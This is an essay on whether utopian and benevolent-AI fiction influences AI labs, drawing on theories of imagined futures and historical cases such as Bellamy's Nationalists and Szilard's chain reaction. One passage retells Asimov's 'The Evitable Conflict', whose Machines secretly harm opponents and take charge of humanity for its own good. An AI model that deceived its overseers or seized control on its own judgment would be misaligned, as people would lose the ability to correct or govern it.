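# How utopian and benevolent-AI fiction shapes AI lab strategy and public expectations

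## Stories about good AI and the question of their influence

In benevolent-AI fiction, advanced machines are mostly good for the people who live with them. They run economies, fly spaceships, answer questions or keep lonely people company. Some of the people who now lead AI companies admire these stories, and the author they name most often is Iain M. Banks, a Scottish novelist who died in 2013. His Culture series describes a galactic civilisation without money or want. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects some of their remarks. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has praised the novels as the best picture of life after human-level AI. Some leaders have also written their own essays about the abundant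 future they expect their technology to bring.

People disagree about whether this admiration reflects influence. In 2019 The Economist's *To understand the tech lords, look to their libraries* credited science fiction with leaving "an indelible mark" on some of the world's richest people, and recommended starting with the genre to learn how the builders of the future think. When the magazine Nautilus interviewed six science-fiction authors about technology billionaires and their reading, the novelist N.K. Jemisin answered, "I don't think they're influenced by any science fiction." She suspects they claim to be influenced because they think it makes them seem smart.

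An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the usual examples. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, although definitions vary and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which covers any mind that far outdoes human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". In one imagined route to superintelligence, a machine of roughly human ability designs a better machine, which then designs a better one still. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or humanity, intend. Writers who invent benevolent machines mostly assume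 this work is already done. Asimov's robots obey built-in laws, and Banks's machines are well disposed to people before the novels begin.

The labs are open about their ambitions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company." It also quotes Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he means many highly intelligent models that use computers, work for weeks without supervision and cooperate with one another. Until recently such visions came from futurists and novelists, but by late 2026 people read them at a time when AI agents are in wide use. These agents, such as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, are models that operate a computer and carry out tasks with many steps by themselves. The strongest often finish software jobs that would take a skilled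 person a day or more. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, but a reader who runs an AI lab can now try to build the kind of machine that Asimov's readers could only imagine in 1950.

### From Asimov's Machines to *Her*

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950. It is set in 2052, when the Earth has four regions, each with a supercomputer, called a Machine, that manages the economy. When small errors appear, Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that an anti-Machine society is disobeying instructions to discredit the Machines, and he wants to suppress the society. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have secretly done slight harm to a few of their opponents because they judge that humanity needs them, and they now interpret the rule against harming a human being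 as a rule against harming humanity. Byerley is horrified. Calvin replies that people never controlled their own future, and that the Machines will at least manage it well. Asimov returned to the idea in more than a dozen stories between 1955 and 1983 about Multivac, a government computer that answers questions in ordinary language and helps direct the world's affairs.

The American writer Richard Brautigan gives a gentler picture in *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (1967), a short poem he wrote while poet-in-residence at the California Institute of Technology. Mammals and computers share a meadow in "mutually programming harmony", and people, freed from work, return to nature under the machines' care. Readers have never agreed on whether Brautigan meant it. Impatient asides such as "(it has to be!)" sound like sincere longing to some and mockery to others, and *Poetry and science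 fiction* reads the poem as an ecological dystopia whose tone undercuts the utopia it describes. Amodei took the title of his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, from this poem.

The computer in the television series *Star Trek* replies when the crew speak to it, but it governs nobody. For many years the actress Majel Barrett provided its voice. It seems calm partly because of its visual design. Gene Roddenberry, who created the series, asked for instrument panels without much activity on them, and the designer Michael Okuda's plain displays for *The Next Generation* made the technology look more advanced because they showed so little.

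Banks's Culture goes furthest, with superintelligent machines called Minds running its ships and artificial habitats. Goods are so plentiful that nobody needs work or money, a condition known as post-scarcity. The Culture's humans are free to do as they like, and many of the plots follow the few who choose to work for its diplomatic or espionage services, among societies that live by other rules. Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is much smaller in scale and follows a man named Theodore, who develops a relationship with Samantha, an artificially intelligent operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson.

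"Benevolent" therefore covers very different arrangements. A lab that set out to build a Mind would be making a ruler, while one that set out to build the *Star Trek* computer would be making a tool, and Samantha is neither. A lab leader who cites only "science fiction" in general reveals little about what the lab intends.

All these works contrast with an older, darker tradition. Portella (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, traces it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* to *The Matrix* and the *Terminator* films, and finds the fear of rebellious machines in most of it. He argues that the rebellion plot has drawn attention away from a less dramatic danger, in which people hand control of society to faulty automated systems that never become conscious. The two traditions also overlap more than they seem to, since from Byerley's point of view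 "The Evitable Conflict" is a story about machines that take charge of humanity without its consent.

### Five possible connections

Researchers have categorised the ways fiction can influence science. For the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a part in six areas: research focus, career choice, the formation of communities, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of possible societies. In *Better Made Up*, Bassett, Steinmueller and Voss (2013) drew up a similar list for technology in general, and regarded inventions taken directly from fiction as the exception. These lists are a good guide to where to look for influence, but they are less useful for judging whether a lab leader who loves Banks and wants to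 build superintelligence would have wanted to build it anyway.

A story may be connected to a lab's conduct in at least five ways. A reader may take a goal from the story. A lab may borrow the story's vocabulary for a goal it already has. Its leaders may cite the story to justify a choice they made for other reasons. The story may help the lab attract staff, money or public support, whether or not its leaders have read it. Or the same kind of person may like both the story and the work, without either causing the other. Each of these connections should leave different evidence.

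Fiction does sometimes directly inspire technical work. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying, unsuccessfully, to design a pulley that could haul things into space, because Arthur C. Clarke had put a space elevator in a novel. Dillon (2022) recounts the episode in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, but adds that such claims are rare and often apocryphal. For example, popular accounts credit Clarke with inventing the communications satellite in fiction, but he proposed it in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*. According to Bassett and colleagues, Clarke later conceded that he might have owed something to George O. Smith, whose magazine stories featured a relay satellite in orbit around Venus. They also cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that several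 people commonly make the same discovery because the possibility is already "in the air".

If a novel gave a lab its goal, one would expect the lab's leader to have read it before forming the goal, the goal to include some detail specific to the novel, and leaders who had never read it to have different goals. A wish to build machines smarter than people is not evidence of a novel's influence, because that ambition, as *Superintelligence and Law* points out, is as old as the field of AI. A plan to abolish money, or to hand government to benevolent machines, would be stronger evidence.

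People borrow words and images from fiction much more easily than goals. William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer* made "cyberspace" a common word, although Gibson says the real internet is nothing like the one he described. One of Dillon's interviewees, who worked on network technology, recalled that the book gave the team no research ideas but made them think about a cooler interface. Musk named SpaceX's rocket-landing droneships after spaceships in Banks's novels, and DeepMind named a meeting room after Banks. If a project has borrowed only vocabulary from fiction, the borrowed terms should appear mostly in names, speeches and slogans, often after the project has begun, and engineers could replace them all without changing a design.

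Vocabulary can still do harm. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert describe how speculative elements of science fiction enter corporate, political and research talk and become strategic communication and expectations. Boucher and McAvan think that the Culture supplies a "convenient imaginative vocabulary" for strong AI, and that people who use it may stop noticing questions about power and democratic control. This could in principle be tested by checking whether people who describe the future in Banks's terms raise those questions less often than people who describe the same technology in plain terms.

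Jemisin told Nautilus that powerful people "made a choice, then blamed a book" to dodge or dilute their own responsibility. Boucher and McAvan hold a milder version of this view. They deny that Banks's novels strictly determine what technology leaders do, and describe a particular reading of them as ready-made material that leaders can use when they need to justify or to inspire. If leaders do decide first and cite fiction later, they should cite it often to journalists, regulators and investors, but rarely in the papers that record how the lab made its decisions. They would also keep a policy even if the story they had cited for it became an embarrassment and they stopped mentioning it.

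A leader's misreading of a novel is weaker evidence than it seems that he is using it as justification, though critics often rely on it. Musk's admiration for Banks's Culture, for example, looks convenient because a billionaire with his influence would have no place in it. But Cory Doctorow's first novel describes how badly an economy based on reputation would turn out, and excited readers have written to tell him they were off to build the technology in it. By their own account, the novel moved them to act even though they got its lesson backwards. A leader who ignores Banks's politics may likewise be a careless enthusiast, or he may be using Banks as cover. The dates and audiences of his remarks are better evidence than how well he understood the books.

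A lab can also benefit from the stories that potential employees, investors and voters have read. One researcher told Dillon that Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on their decision to pursue a career in cognitive robotics. A major British AI research centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and another researcher took the names as a signal that it was important to read them. Dillon sees a risk in this, since shared books that bind a community can also exclude people who grew up with different ones. If stories help labs attract staff and support, we would expect employees to mention them when explaining why they joined, and investors or voters who have encountered hopeful stories to back AI more readily than similar people who have not. Experiments can test the prediction about voters. Interviews with researchers are a weaker test of whether stories influence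 career choices, because they leave out people who loved Asimov as children but chose other careers.

One easily overlooked possibility is that the same people are drawn to both science fiction and technology, without either interest causing the other. Doctorow remembers buying up the 25-cent rack at a science-fiction bookshop in Toronto in the same years that he discovered personal computers and modems, and he warns against treating either enthusiasm as the source of the other. Charles Stross, another novelist in the Nautilus interviews, thinks that Silicon Valley now selects for people who already share its belief that the right technology can solve every human problem, and he finds the same belief underlying the science fiction of the early twentieth century. If they are right, a fondness for Banks should be about as common among programmers who have nothing to do with AI as it is inside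 the labs, and labs whose leaders have no interest in novels should pursue the same aims at the same speed. Films alone cannot explain why powerful people chase the all-powerful machine, though Portella suggests they do so "simply because they all watched the same movies". Hundreds of millions of other people watched those movies too, and very few of them founded an AI lab.

A lab can also resemble a novel because the novelist drew on researchers' hopes, which makes the book look, decades later, like a forecast of what researchers did. Asimov and Clarke both trained in the sciences before they wrote for a living, and Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "Singularity" for the moment when machine intelligence escapes human control, was a computer scientist.

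Several of these connections can hold for the same person. Someone might take an ambition from a novel as a teenager, name a product after the book at thirty and quote it to a parliamentary committee at fifty. Fiction's influence is hard to isolate in practice because there are few useful comparisons. Only a handful of organisations build the most capable models, and their leaders come from similar circles and have read many of the same books. We also cannot observe how Silicon Valley would have developed if Banks had never published.

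## Theories of how imagined futures affect the present

Scholars who study older technologies have the same trouble isolating the influence of stories, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without the promise of cheap atomic power. Most of them work in science and technology studies. They have proposed mechanisms by which a picture of the future could change what people fund, build or permit today. They mostly read speeches, budgets, forecasts and government plans, and fiction interests them when its images appear there. *Methodological Pointers*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, gives the example of *Frankenstein*, which became an emblem of technology out of control and still inspires names for new fears, such as "Frankenfoods".

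### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009 for the futures that nations pursue through science and technology. Jasanoff widened the term in the 2015 book *Dreamscapes of Modernity* to cover companies, social movements and professional societies. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne quote her 2015 definition in *Shaping the future*: "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Under the full definition, people who hold such a vision also share an idea of how society should work, and believe that advances in science and technology can create that society and will benefit from it.

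A vision counts as a sociotechnical imaginary only if many people share it, institutions have stabilised it and somebody performs it in public. Institutions can stabilise a vision by, for instance, writing it into budgets, laws and training courses that outlast any one leader. People can perform it in speeches, demonstrations or launch ceremonies. A lab leader's private love of the Culture novels meets none of these conditions. The Harvard programme's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* excludes individual visions unless they "take hold in other minds" and people start working to make them real, although people who lead institutions may be especially good at making this happen.

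Imagined futures affect the present through a feedback loop. Officials or executives describe a future that seems good and attainable, which helps them justify spending on the technology. The Harvard programme's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* explains that when the technology advances, the success reinforces the vision and makes the next round of spending easier to defend. After enough rounds, people no longer notice that the plan rests on assumptions about society as much as about machines. The British Society for Literature and Science's 2017 review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* observes that science fiction habitually shows social and technical change together, while Jasanoff complains that many nonfiction accounts of technology keep them apart.

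In *Containing the Atom* (2009), Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, whose main task was "containment". South Korea's programme grew out of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, and South Korean officials spoke of "atoms for development". The South Korean state imported the technology and then made it part of its own scientific and political practice. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions underlay very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. An accident might look like the state's failure to people who expect it to contain the atom, but like a reason to master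 reactors better to people who think of them as national development.

The two countries also differed in ways that had little to do with imagined futures. South Korea had almost no oil or gas, a centrally planned energy policy and, until 1987, an authoritarian government that allowed little protest. American utilities, many of them private, had nearly stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. South Korea kept building after it became a democracy, which is some evidence that the vision mattered independently of the regime, but the state-owned utility and the reactor industry also outlived the regime, and both had an interest in more reactors. A better test would compare countries with similar politics, fuel supplies and industries but different public visions. If they responded to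 the same accident in the same way, Jasanoff and Kim's explanation would be much weaker.

### How a small group's vision spreads

Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist of science, studied an earlier stage, when only a few enthusiasts share a vision. His 2015 case was synthetic biology, the attempt to engineer living cells from standard parts. In his terms, a vanguard is a small group that deliberately works towards a future wider society has not yet accepted, and that future is a vanguard vision. The group's authority comes from being close to the technology. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies the idea to essays by Altman and Amodei, and adds that a vanguard claims the right to define which futures are possible and which are desirable.

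A vanguard has to recruit people who control money, jobs and publicity to turn its vision into an imaginary. It wins them over by describing the future it wants and showing early results. Synthetic biologists also recruited students through an annual competition in which teams build biological systems from a shared catalogue of parts. Universities and funding agencies then create posts and programmes, and people who have never met the founders begin to plan around the same future. Jasanoff calls a vision at this stage "communally adopted".

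Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, asks who counts as the collective in this last step. Suppose nearly everyone at an AI lab, most of its investors and a few government ministers expect machines to end scarcity, while most citizens have never considered it. One researcher could call this a corporate imaginary, since Jasanoff accepts that companies can have imaginaries, and another could call it a vanguard vision. The choice matters because "imaginary" suggests a degree of public agreement that the lab may not have.

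Hilgartner's account would be weaker if officials often adopted a vanguard's plans before hearing from the vanguard, or if recruitment made no difference to which visions spread. It would also explain less than it seems to if the public adopted a technology but ignored the future the vanguard envisioned for it. This is easy to imagine with AI, since someone can use a chatbot at work every day and want nothing to do with superintelligence.

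### Promises that become obligations

In his 1993 doctoral thesis, *Promising Technology*, the Dutch technology scholar Harro van Lente studied more specific claims than a nation's dream of development, and described how a promise can become a requirement. Researchers announce that a technology could do something valuable. Funders accept the claim and provide money, staff and some protection from demands for immediate results. The researchers are then obliged to deliver, so they turn the promise into technical targets and organise their work around them. When they hit a target, or come close, they can make a larger promise, and the cycle starts again.

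Computer chips are the standard example of a prediction that became a requirement. In 1965 Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. By the 1990s chip companies were publishing joint roadmaps that listed what their suppliers would have to achieve, and by when, to maintain that pace. Engineers were now expected to keep up with the predicted rate, although no law of physics guaranteed that they could.

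AI offers a more direct example. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft tied the promise of AGI to a verifiable sum of money by agreeing that a system would qualify as AGI once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more at a $300 billion valuation, in a round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank. One stated purpose was to fund AGI research.

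Van Lente's cycle belongs to the sociology of expectations, a field that Mads Borup and colleagues surveyed in 2006. The field's central claim is that forecasts can help bring about what they predict. In Barkett's summary, people who promise a technology attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make success more likely. False forecasts can also have effects, because laboratories may hire and governments may legislate in anticipation of a technology that never arrives.

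It is hard to tell a forecast that caused progress from one that was merely accurate. Moore may just have understood the economics of chipmaking very well. If van Lente is right, work should move towards the promised targets after funders accept them, and researchers should neglect equally good lines of work that nobody promised. If laboratories would have chosen the same targets anyway, or if funders routinely let people break promises without consequences, the promises would not have become requirements.

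In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the German sociologist Jens Beckert argues that investors often cannot calculate the odds of success, especially for a technology that has never existed, so they choose a believable account of what will happen and act as if it were true. He calls such accounts fictional expectations because, like novels, they describe a world that nobody can observe, not because they are false. Unlike readers of a novel, investors stake money on these accounts and revise them when events turn out differently. Investors who share an account can also coordinate, because each can expect the others to pay for the factories, software and staff that the venture needs.

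Beckert's argument helps explain why a vague promise can be useful. Belsunces Gonçalves cites work by van Lente, Spitters and Peine which found that technologies with broad or unclear uses attract a wider range of expectations. When one hope fails, promoters of such a technology can move to another, whereas the makers of a narrow product such as insulin have no other use to promote. On this view, hopes for AGI, which its promoters expect to be useful for almost everything, should be unusually resistant to disappointment.

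To test Beckert's idea, a researcher could show investors the same accounts, patents and costs but different stories about the future. If the investors' bids hardly changed, fictional expectations would matter little. The order of events also matters. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which reported that larger models perform better, gained credibility from the later success of ChatGPT. An investor who bought in after using ChatGPT may have been responding more to a working product than to a story.

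### Inventions that work on screen

Of these theorists, David Kirby, who studies science in cinema, addresses fiction most directly. In a 2010 article he introduced the "diegetic prototype", a technology that exists within the world of a story ("diegetic" is film scholars' term for anything in that world). The fictional invention works every time, ordinary characters use it easily, and the plot gives them a reason to need it, whereas a physical prototype breaks down, costs too much and needs an expert on hand. Audiences can therefore come to see the technology as possible, useful and safe before anyone has built it, and its developers may find it easier to raise money.

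Kirby's best-known case is the gesture-controlled computer in Steven Spielberg's film *Minority Report* (2002), on which Tom Cruise's character sorts images by moving his gloved hands in the air. John Underkoffler, an engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed it for the film. He worked out a consistent language of gestures, as he would have for a real machine, and later co-founded a company that built a working version. The idea came from an engineer rather than a novelist, and the film publicized it to millions of people.

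Voice assistants are another obvious candidate for Kirby's mechanism, because audiences had watched people talk to computers for decades before such products went on sale. But successful examples are easy to find in hindsight, and films have shown flying cars working well for generations without their coming into common use. Kirby's mechanism would be weak if inventions that look attractive in popular films won no more funding or public acceptance than similar inventions that no film had shown. A fair test would have to count the failures and separate films that engineers helped to design from films that they only watched.

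### Recent studies of AI

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI, mostly by reading documents. Belsunces Gonçalves examines statements by AGI's leading promoters and argues that they sustain "deep hype". Deep hype promises a transformation of civilisation at an undefined future date, so its promises are nearly impossible to check in the present, whereas ordinary hype surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints. He finds uncertainty in nine areas. Four are part of the idea of AGI (what it means, what it is for, when it will come and what it is worth), and five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. He argues that promoters manage this uncertainty with what he calls sociotechnical fictions. His *Sociotechnical Fictions* develops this notion and distinguishes it from literary and cinematic fiction. He argues that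 sociotechnical fictions circulate inside science and technology, in scenarios, prototypes and technical documents, and that this scientific setting keeps people from recognising them as fiction.

The paper is theoretical and offers no rule for choosing the statements. Some of them are dated forecasts, which are easier to check than the argument allows. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Amodei named 2026 as the earliest possible date for his powerful AI, and in 2025 Hassabis said that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Two of these dates are still ahead. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is "almost entirely speculative" and owes more to finance than to scientific progress. That view is less plausible now, given the work that AI agents already do.

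Belsunces Gonçalves's concept of deep hype also seems to fit almost anything a lab leader could say about AGI. He counts both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction as deep hype, because both make AI companies seem important. He treats short timelines as a way to create urgency and long ones as a way to avoid accountability. The concept would be more useful if he named a kind of statement that it excludes, or predicted that investors would stay even after a series of dated promises had clearly failed.

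*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. *The Problem* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants faster AI development. The third text is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harms AI already causes. The paper compares the future each text describes, its view of the present social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and its view of how much people can change. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for dangerous development. Andreessen expects markets and technology to produce abundance if governments don't interfere, and DAIR insists on the right not to build a harmful system at all.

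Despite these disagreements, Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three camps, arguing that each presents one future as inevitable unless people adopt its remedy. That condition weakens their conclusion. A doctor who warns that an infection will kill a patient unless he takes antibiotics does not think the death is inevitable, and MIRI's demand for an off switch makes sense only if people can still choose to use it. The comparison also uses only one text per camp, so it cannot show how far each camp's members agree. Oldenburg and Papyshev find deterministic assumptions in government policy too, such as the computing threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which ties risk to the amount of computation used in training. A theory of influence has to explain how such ideas reach policymakers, but they say they do not know whether this happens by lobbying, through the media or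 in some other way.

*Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026) reports on 40 interviews that Richter, Christian Katzenbach and Jing Zeng used to compare visions of AI in Germany (12 interviews), the United States (18) and China (10). Most of the interviewees were experts from companies, universities, the media and non-governmental organisations. The interviews lasted between 30 and 60 minutes, and the team coded each one for who was promoting which future, how desirable that future was and what it might lead to.

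Interviewees in all three countries talked about an AI race and a fear of being left behind. Germans connected the race with digital sovereignty and well-regulated innovation, Americans with global dominance, and Chinese interviewees with national pride and worries about a shortage of advanced chips. But there were also sharp disagreements within countries. Many American academics, journalists and campaigners rejected both utopian and apocalyptic views of AI and saw it as a tool. "A hammer does nothing," said one, who objected to sentences in which AI does things by itself. Such divisions should be rarer if each nation had a single imaginary, as the early work on nuclear power could suggest.

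The Chinese results are the least reliable. Seven of the ten interviewees in China came from universities, and none came from the media or non-governmental organisations, partly because journalists declined to take part. One of the three Chinese "imaginaries" is a tech culture that chases quick returns and does long-term harm. This is a complaint about the present, so it does not seem to fit a definition that requires a vision of a desirable future.

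Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compared three European Union documents: the ethics guidelines an expert group wrote in 2019, the binding AI Act of 2024, and the voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models. They coded each for eight features, including the future it describes, whom it makes responsible, and whether it treats AI as a problem or a solution. The expert group warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning and gave citizens a role. The later documents rely more on risk categories, model reports and audits. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the EU has absorbed Silicon Valley's technosolutionism, the habit of treating social problems as technical ones.

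The documents did change, but it is much less certain why. Lawyers and engineers tend to turn broad principles into procedures whenever they write enforceable rules, for aircraft and medicines as well as for AI. Andreessen, who speaks for one influential part of Silicon Valley, treats regulation as an obstacle, yet the EU passed the world's first comprehensive AI law. Oleart and Flores Moleón would answer that the law still assumes AI is coming and will mostly do good. It may, but by the same reasoning they could have found Silicon Valley's influence even if the EU had passed no law. They also report that technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other industry, and their comparison of texts cannot separate the effect of that spending from the effect of a shared vision.

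### Vision, money and power

A critic can make two complaints about the whole field. The theories seem to fit any outcome, since researchers can attribute a country's decision to build reactors to one imaginary and a decision to stop to another. They also seldom separate a vision's effects from what its supporters' wealth or authority would have achieved without it. The popularity of the main concept makes these problems worse. Hendriks and colleagues started with 1,823 publications that cited Jasanoff and Kim, and kept 306 articles that made serious use of the concept. These came from 150 journals, 105 of which had published only one such article. Hendriks and colleagues see promise in this spread, but warn that repeated use can separate a concept from the theory that gave it meaning.

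The choice of evidence also introduces a bias. Official texts favour the imaginations of elites, as the Harvard programme's own guidance acknowledges, and the STEPS Centre, a British research centre on sustainability, likewise asks whose imaginaries are accessible to researchers. Powerful people leave more documents, so researchers who rely on them will tend to find that powerful people's visions prevailed, whether or not those visions influenced the outcome.

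Defenders have a good reply to part of this criticism: the Harvard programme states that its style of comparison does not necessarily try to establish causes that hold across cases. The aim is to find assumptions that people rarely notice until they see another country do things differently. The nuclear study achieves that aim because it makes "containment" look like a choice. But a scholar who accepts this reply cannot also claim that an imaginary shaped a policy, as many papers in the field do.

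Barkett offers a bolder defence, arguing that an executive who writes about the fate of civilisation helps to create a new role, the authorised steward of humanity's future, and then acquires the interests that go with it. A sceptic might instead read lab leaders' essays as ordinary signals to investors and regulators, but Barkett thinks this assumes too readily that the leaders already know what they want. If Barkett is right, we would expect leaders to keep to the role in private and sometimes turn down money or power that conflicts with it. If they talk like stewards only in public, the sceptic has the better explanation. One of Richter's American interviewees gives the sceptic slight support, saying that in public the talk is of "AI", but in practice people discuss "specific types of model functions".

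The most useful cases for separating the effects of money and vision are those in which the two change at different times. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later accepted investors under a capped-profit structure, but kept its declared mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. If its research priorities and openness changed soon after the investors arrived, money would be the more likely cause; if they stayed the same, the mission would be a more plausible explanation. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI sought investors when training large models was becoming much more expensive, and that cost could have changed its conduct regardless of who funded it.

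## Historical cases: Bellamy's socialism, atomic power, spaceflight and nanotechnology

In the past, visions of the future and the money to pursue them have often come from different people, and the outcomes are known. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) started a political movement in the United States that had enthusiastic members but almost no funds. Visions of atomic power reached Leo Szilard, a physicist who feared Hitler, while those of spaceflight reached engineers who later worked for armies, and those of nanotechnology reached officials looking for something to fund.

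### Bellamy's Nationalists

Edward Bellamy, a Massachusetts journalist, published *Looking Backward: 2000–1887* in January 1888. Its hero falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that the great business trusts have merged peacefully into one, through which the nation owns all industry. Citizens serve in an "industrial army" from the age of 21 to 45, and each receives the same yearly credit to spend with a card. The book was very popular with American readers, who had just lived through a decade of strikes and slumps, and it soon sold a million copies.

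Unusually good evidence shows that Bellamy's novel moved people to act. In 1888 Cyrus Field Willard, a journalist at the *Boston Globe*, wrote to Bellamy suggesting an association to put the novel's ideas into practice, and Bellamy told him to go ahead. The first Nationalist Club, named for the idea of nationalising industry, was meeting in Boston before the end of the year. At least 165 clubs followed. The movement's magazine claimed more than 500, but that figure may include clubs that lapsed after one or two meetings.

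Bellamy encouraged his readers to expect results soon. In a postscript to later editions he wrote of the coming golden age, "Our children will surely see it." The clubs lectured, published and lobbied for public ownership. In 1891 Massachusetts allowed its towns to run their own gas and electricity works, a measure the Nationalists had campaigned for. Many members then joined the People's Party, or Populists, whose 1892 platform called for government ownership of the railways, telegraphs and telephones. The party's presidential candidate won more than a million votes that year.

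That platform's demand for public ownership predated Bellamy's novel. The Knights of Labor, then a large American union, had called for public railways, telegraphs and telephones in 1884, four years before the book appeared, and farmers who hated the railways' charges could reach the same remedy without reading it. The Nationalists contributed a more attractive picture of where public ownership might lead, and some capable organisers.

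The clubs declined quickly. Bellamy's health and finances failed, the Populists absorbed the most active members, and the movement lost its last national magazine in 1894. By about 1896 the clubs had vanished from national politics. In 1897 some of Bellamy's admirers founded Equality Colony in Washington State, hoping to convert the state and then the continent to socialism. It broke up in 1907 after quarrels among the colonists. The federal government did eventually take over the railways, in December 1917, but it did so to move troops and supplies for the First World War, and it returned the railways to their owners in 1920.

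*Looking Backward* gave the clubs a goal, a name and a programme, and they formed within months of its publication. But they had no rich backers, no army that needed what they proposed and no foreign rival to frighten Congress. Of all the stories considered here, Bellamy's has the clearest link to its readers' actions, but those actions achieved the least.

### Wells, Szilard and the chain reaction

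H.G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free* in 1913. In the novel, scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933 and industry starts using it. Atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war in 1956, and the survivors set up a world government. Wells learned his physics from the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked on radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford. He dedicated the novel to Soddy's popular book on radium.

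Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist teaching in Berlin, read the novel in 1932. He already admired Wells. According to *Moonshine*, a chapter from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, Szilard had read Wells's political tract *The Open Conspiracy* in 1928 and travelled to London the following year to meet him and bid for the Central European rights to his books. *The World Set Free* made a great impression on Szilard, but he later said that he took it as fiction and did not ask himself whether such things could happen. Also in 1932, an acquaintance told him that humanity could escape war only by putting its energies into leaving the Earth. Szilard replied that if he came to believe this he would go into nuclear physics, since only atomic energy could carry people out of the solar system. He then put both the conversation and the novel out of his mind.

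That changed with a newspaper report in September 1933. Rutherford had told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the atom for a source of power was talking moonshine. Szilard, by now a refugee in London, was thinking about the remark at a traffic light. As he crossed the street, it occurred to him that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. Each split nucleus would split two more, so the number would double at every step. In uranium, which later turned out to work, the eightieth step alone would split about half a kilogram. Wells could not have supplied this idea, because nobody discovered the neutron until 1932.

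The story rests largely on Szilard's memory. His published reminiscences are lightly edited transcripts of tapes his wife made, decades after the events, when he talked to visitors. The BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* notes that he told two versions of the traffic-light story. In one, the idea came to him as soon as he read the report on 12 September, and in the other he thought about the problem for weeks and solved it in early October.

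In the spring of 1934, Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. The patent confirms that he wanted secrecy, but his own account is the only evidence of why.

Szilard made no progress toward this goal for the next five years. His first candidate, beryllium, failed because other scientists had published the wrong mass for helium. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements one by one but could not raise it. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, but perhaps he might in Russia. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus during ordinary research into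 how neutrons affect it. "All the things which H. G. Wells had predicted appeared suddenly real to me," he recalled.

Szilard now acted faster than most of his colleagues. He borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and, with Walter Zinn at Columbia University, confirmed in March 1939 that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. He also tried to persuade physicists in America, Britain and France not to publish such results, in case Germany used them. But Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had each thought of the chain reaction independently. Joliot's group published first, which ended the attempt at secrecy. In August Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about uranium research.

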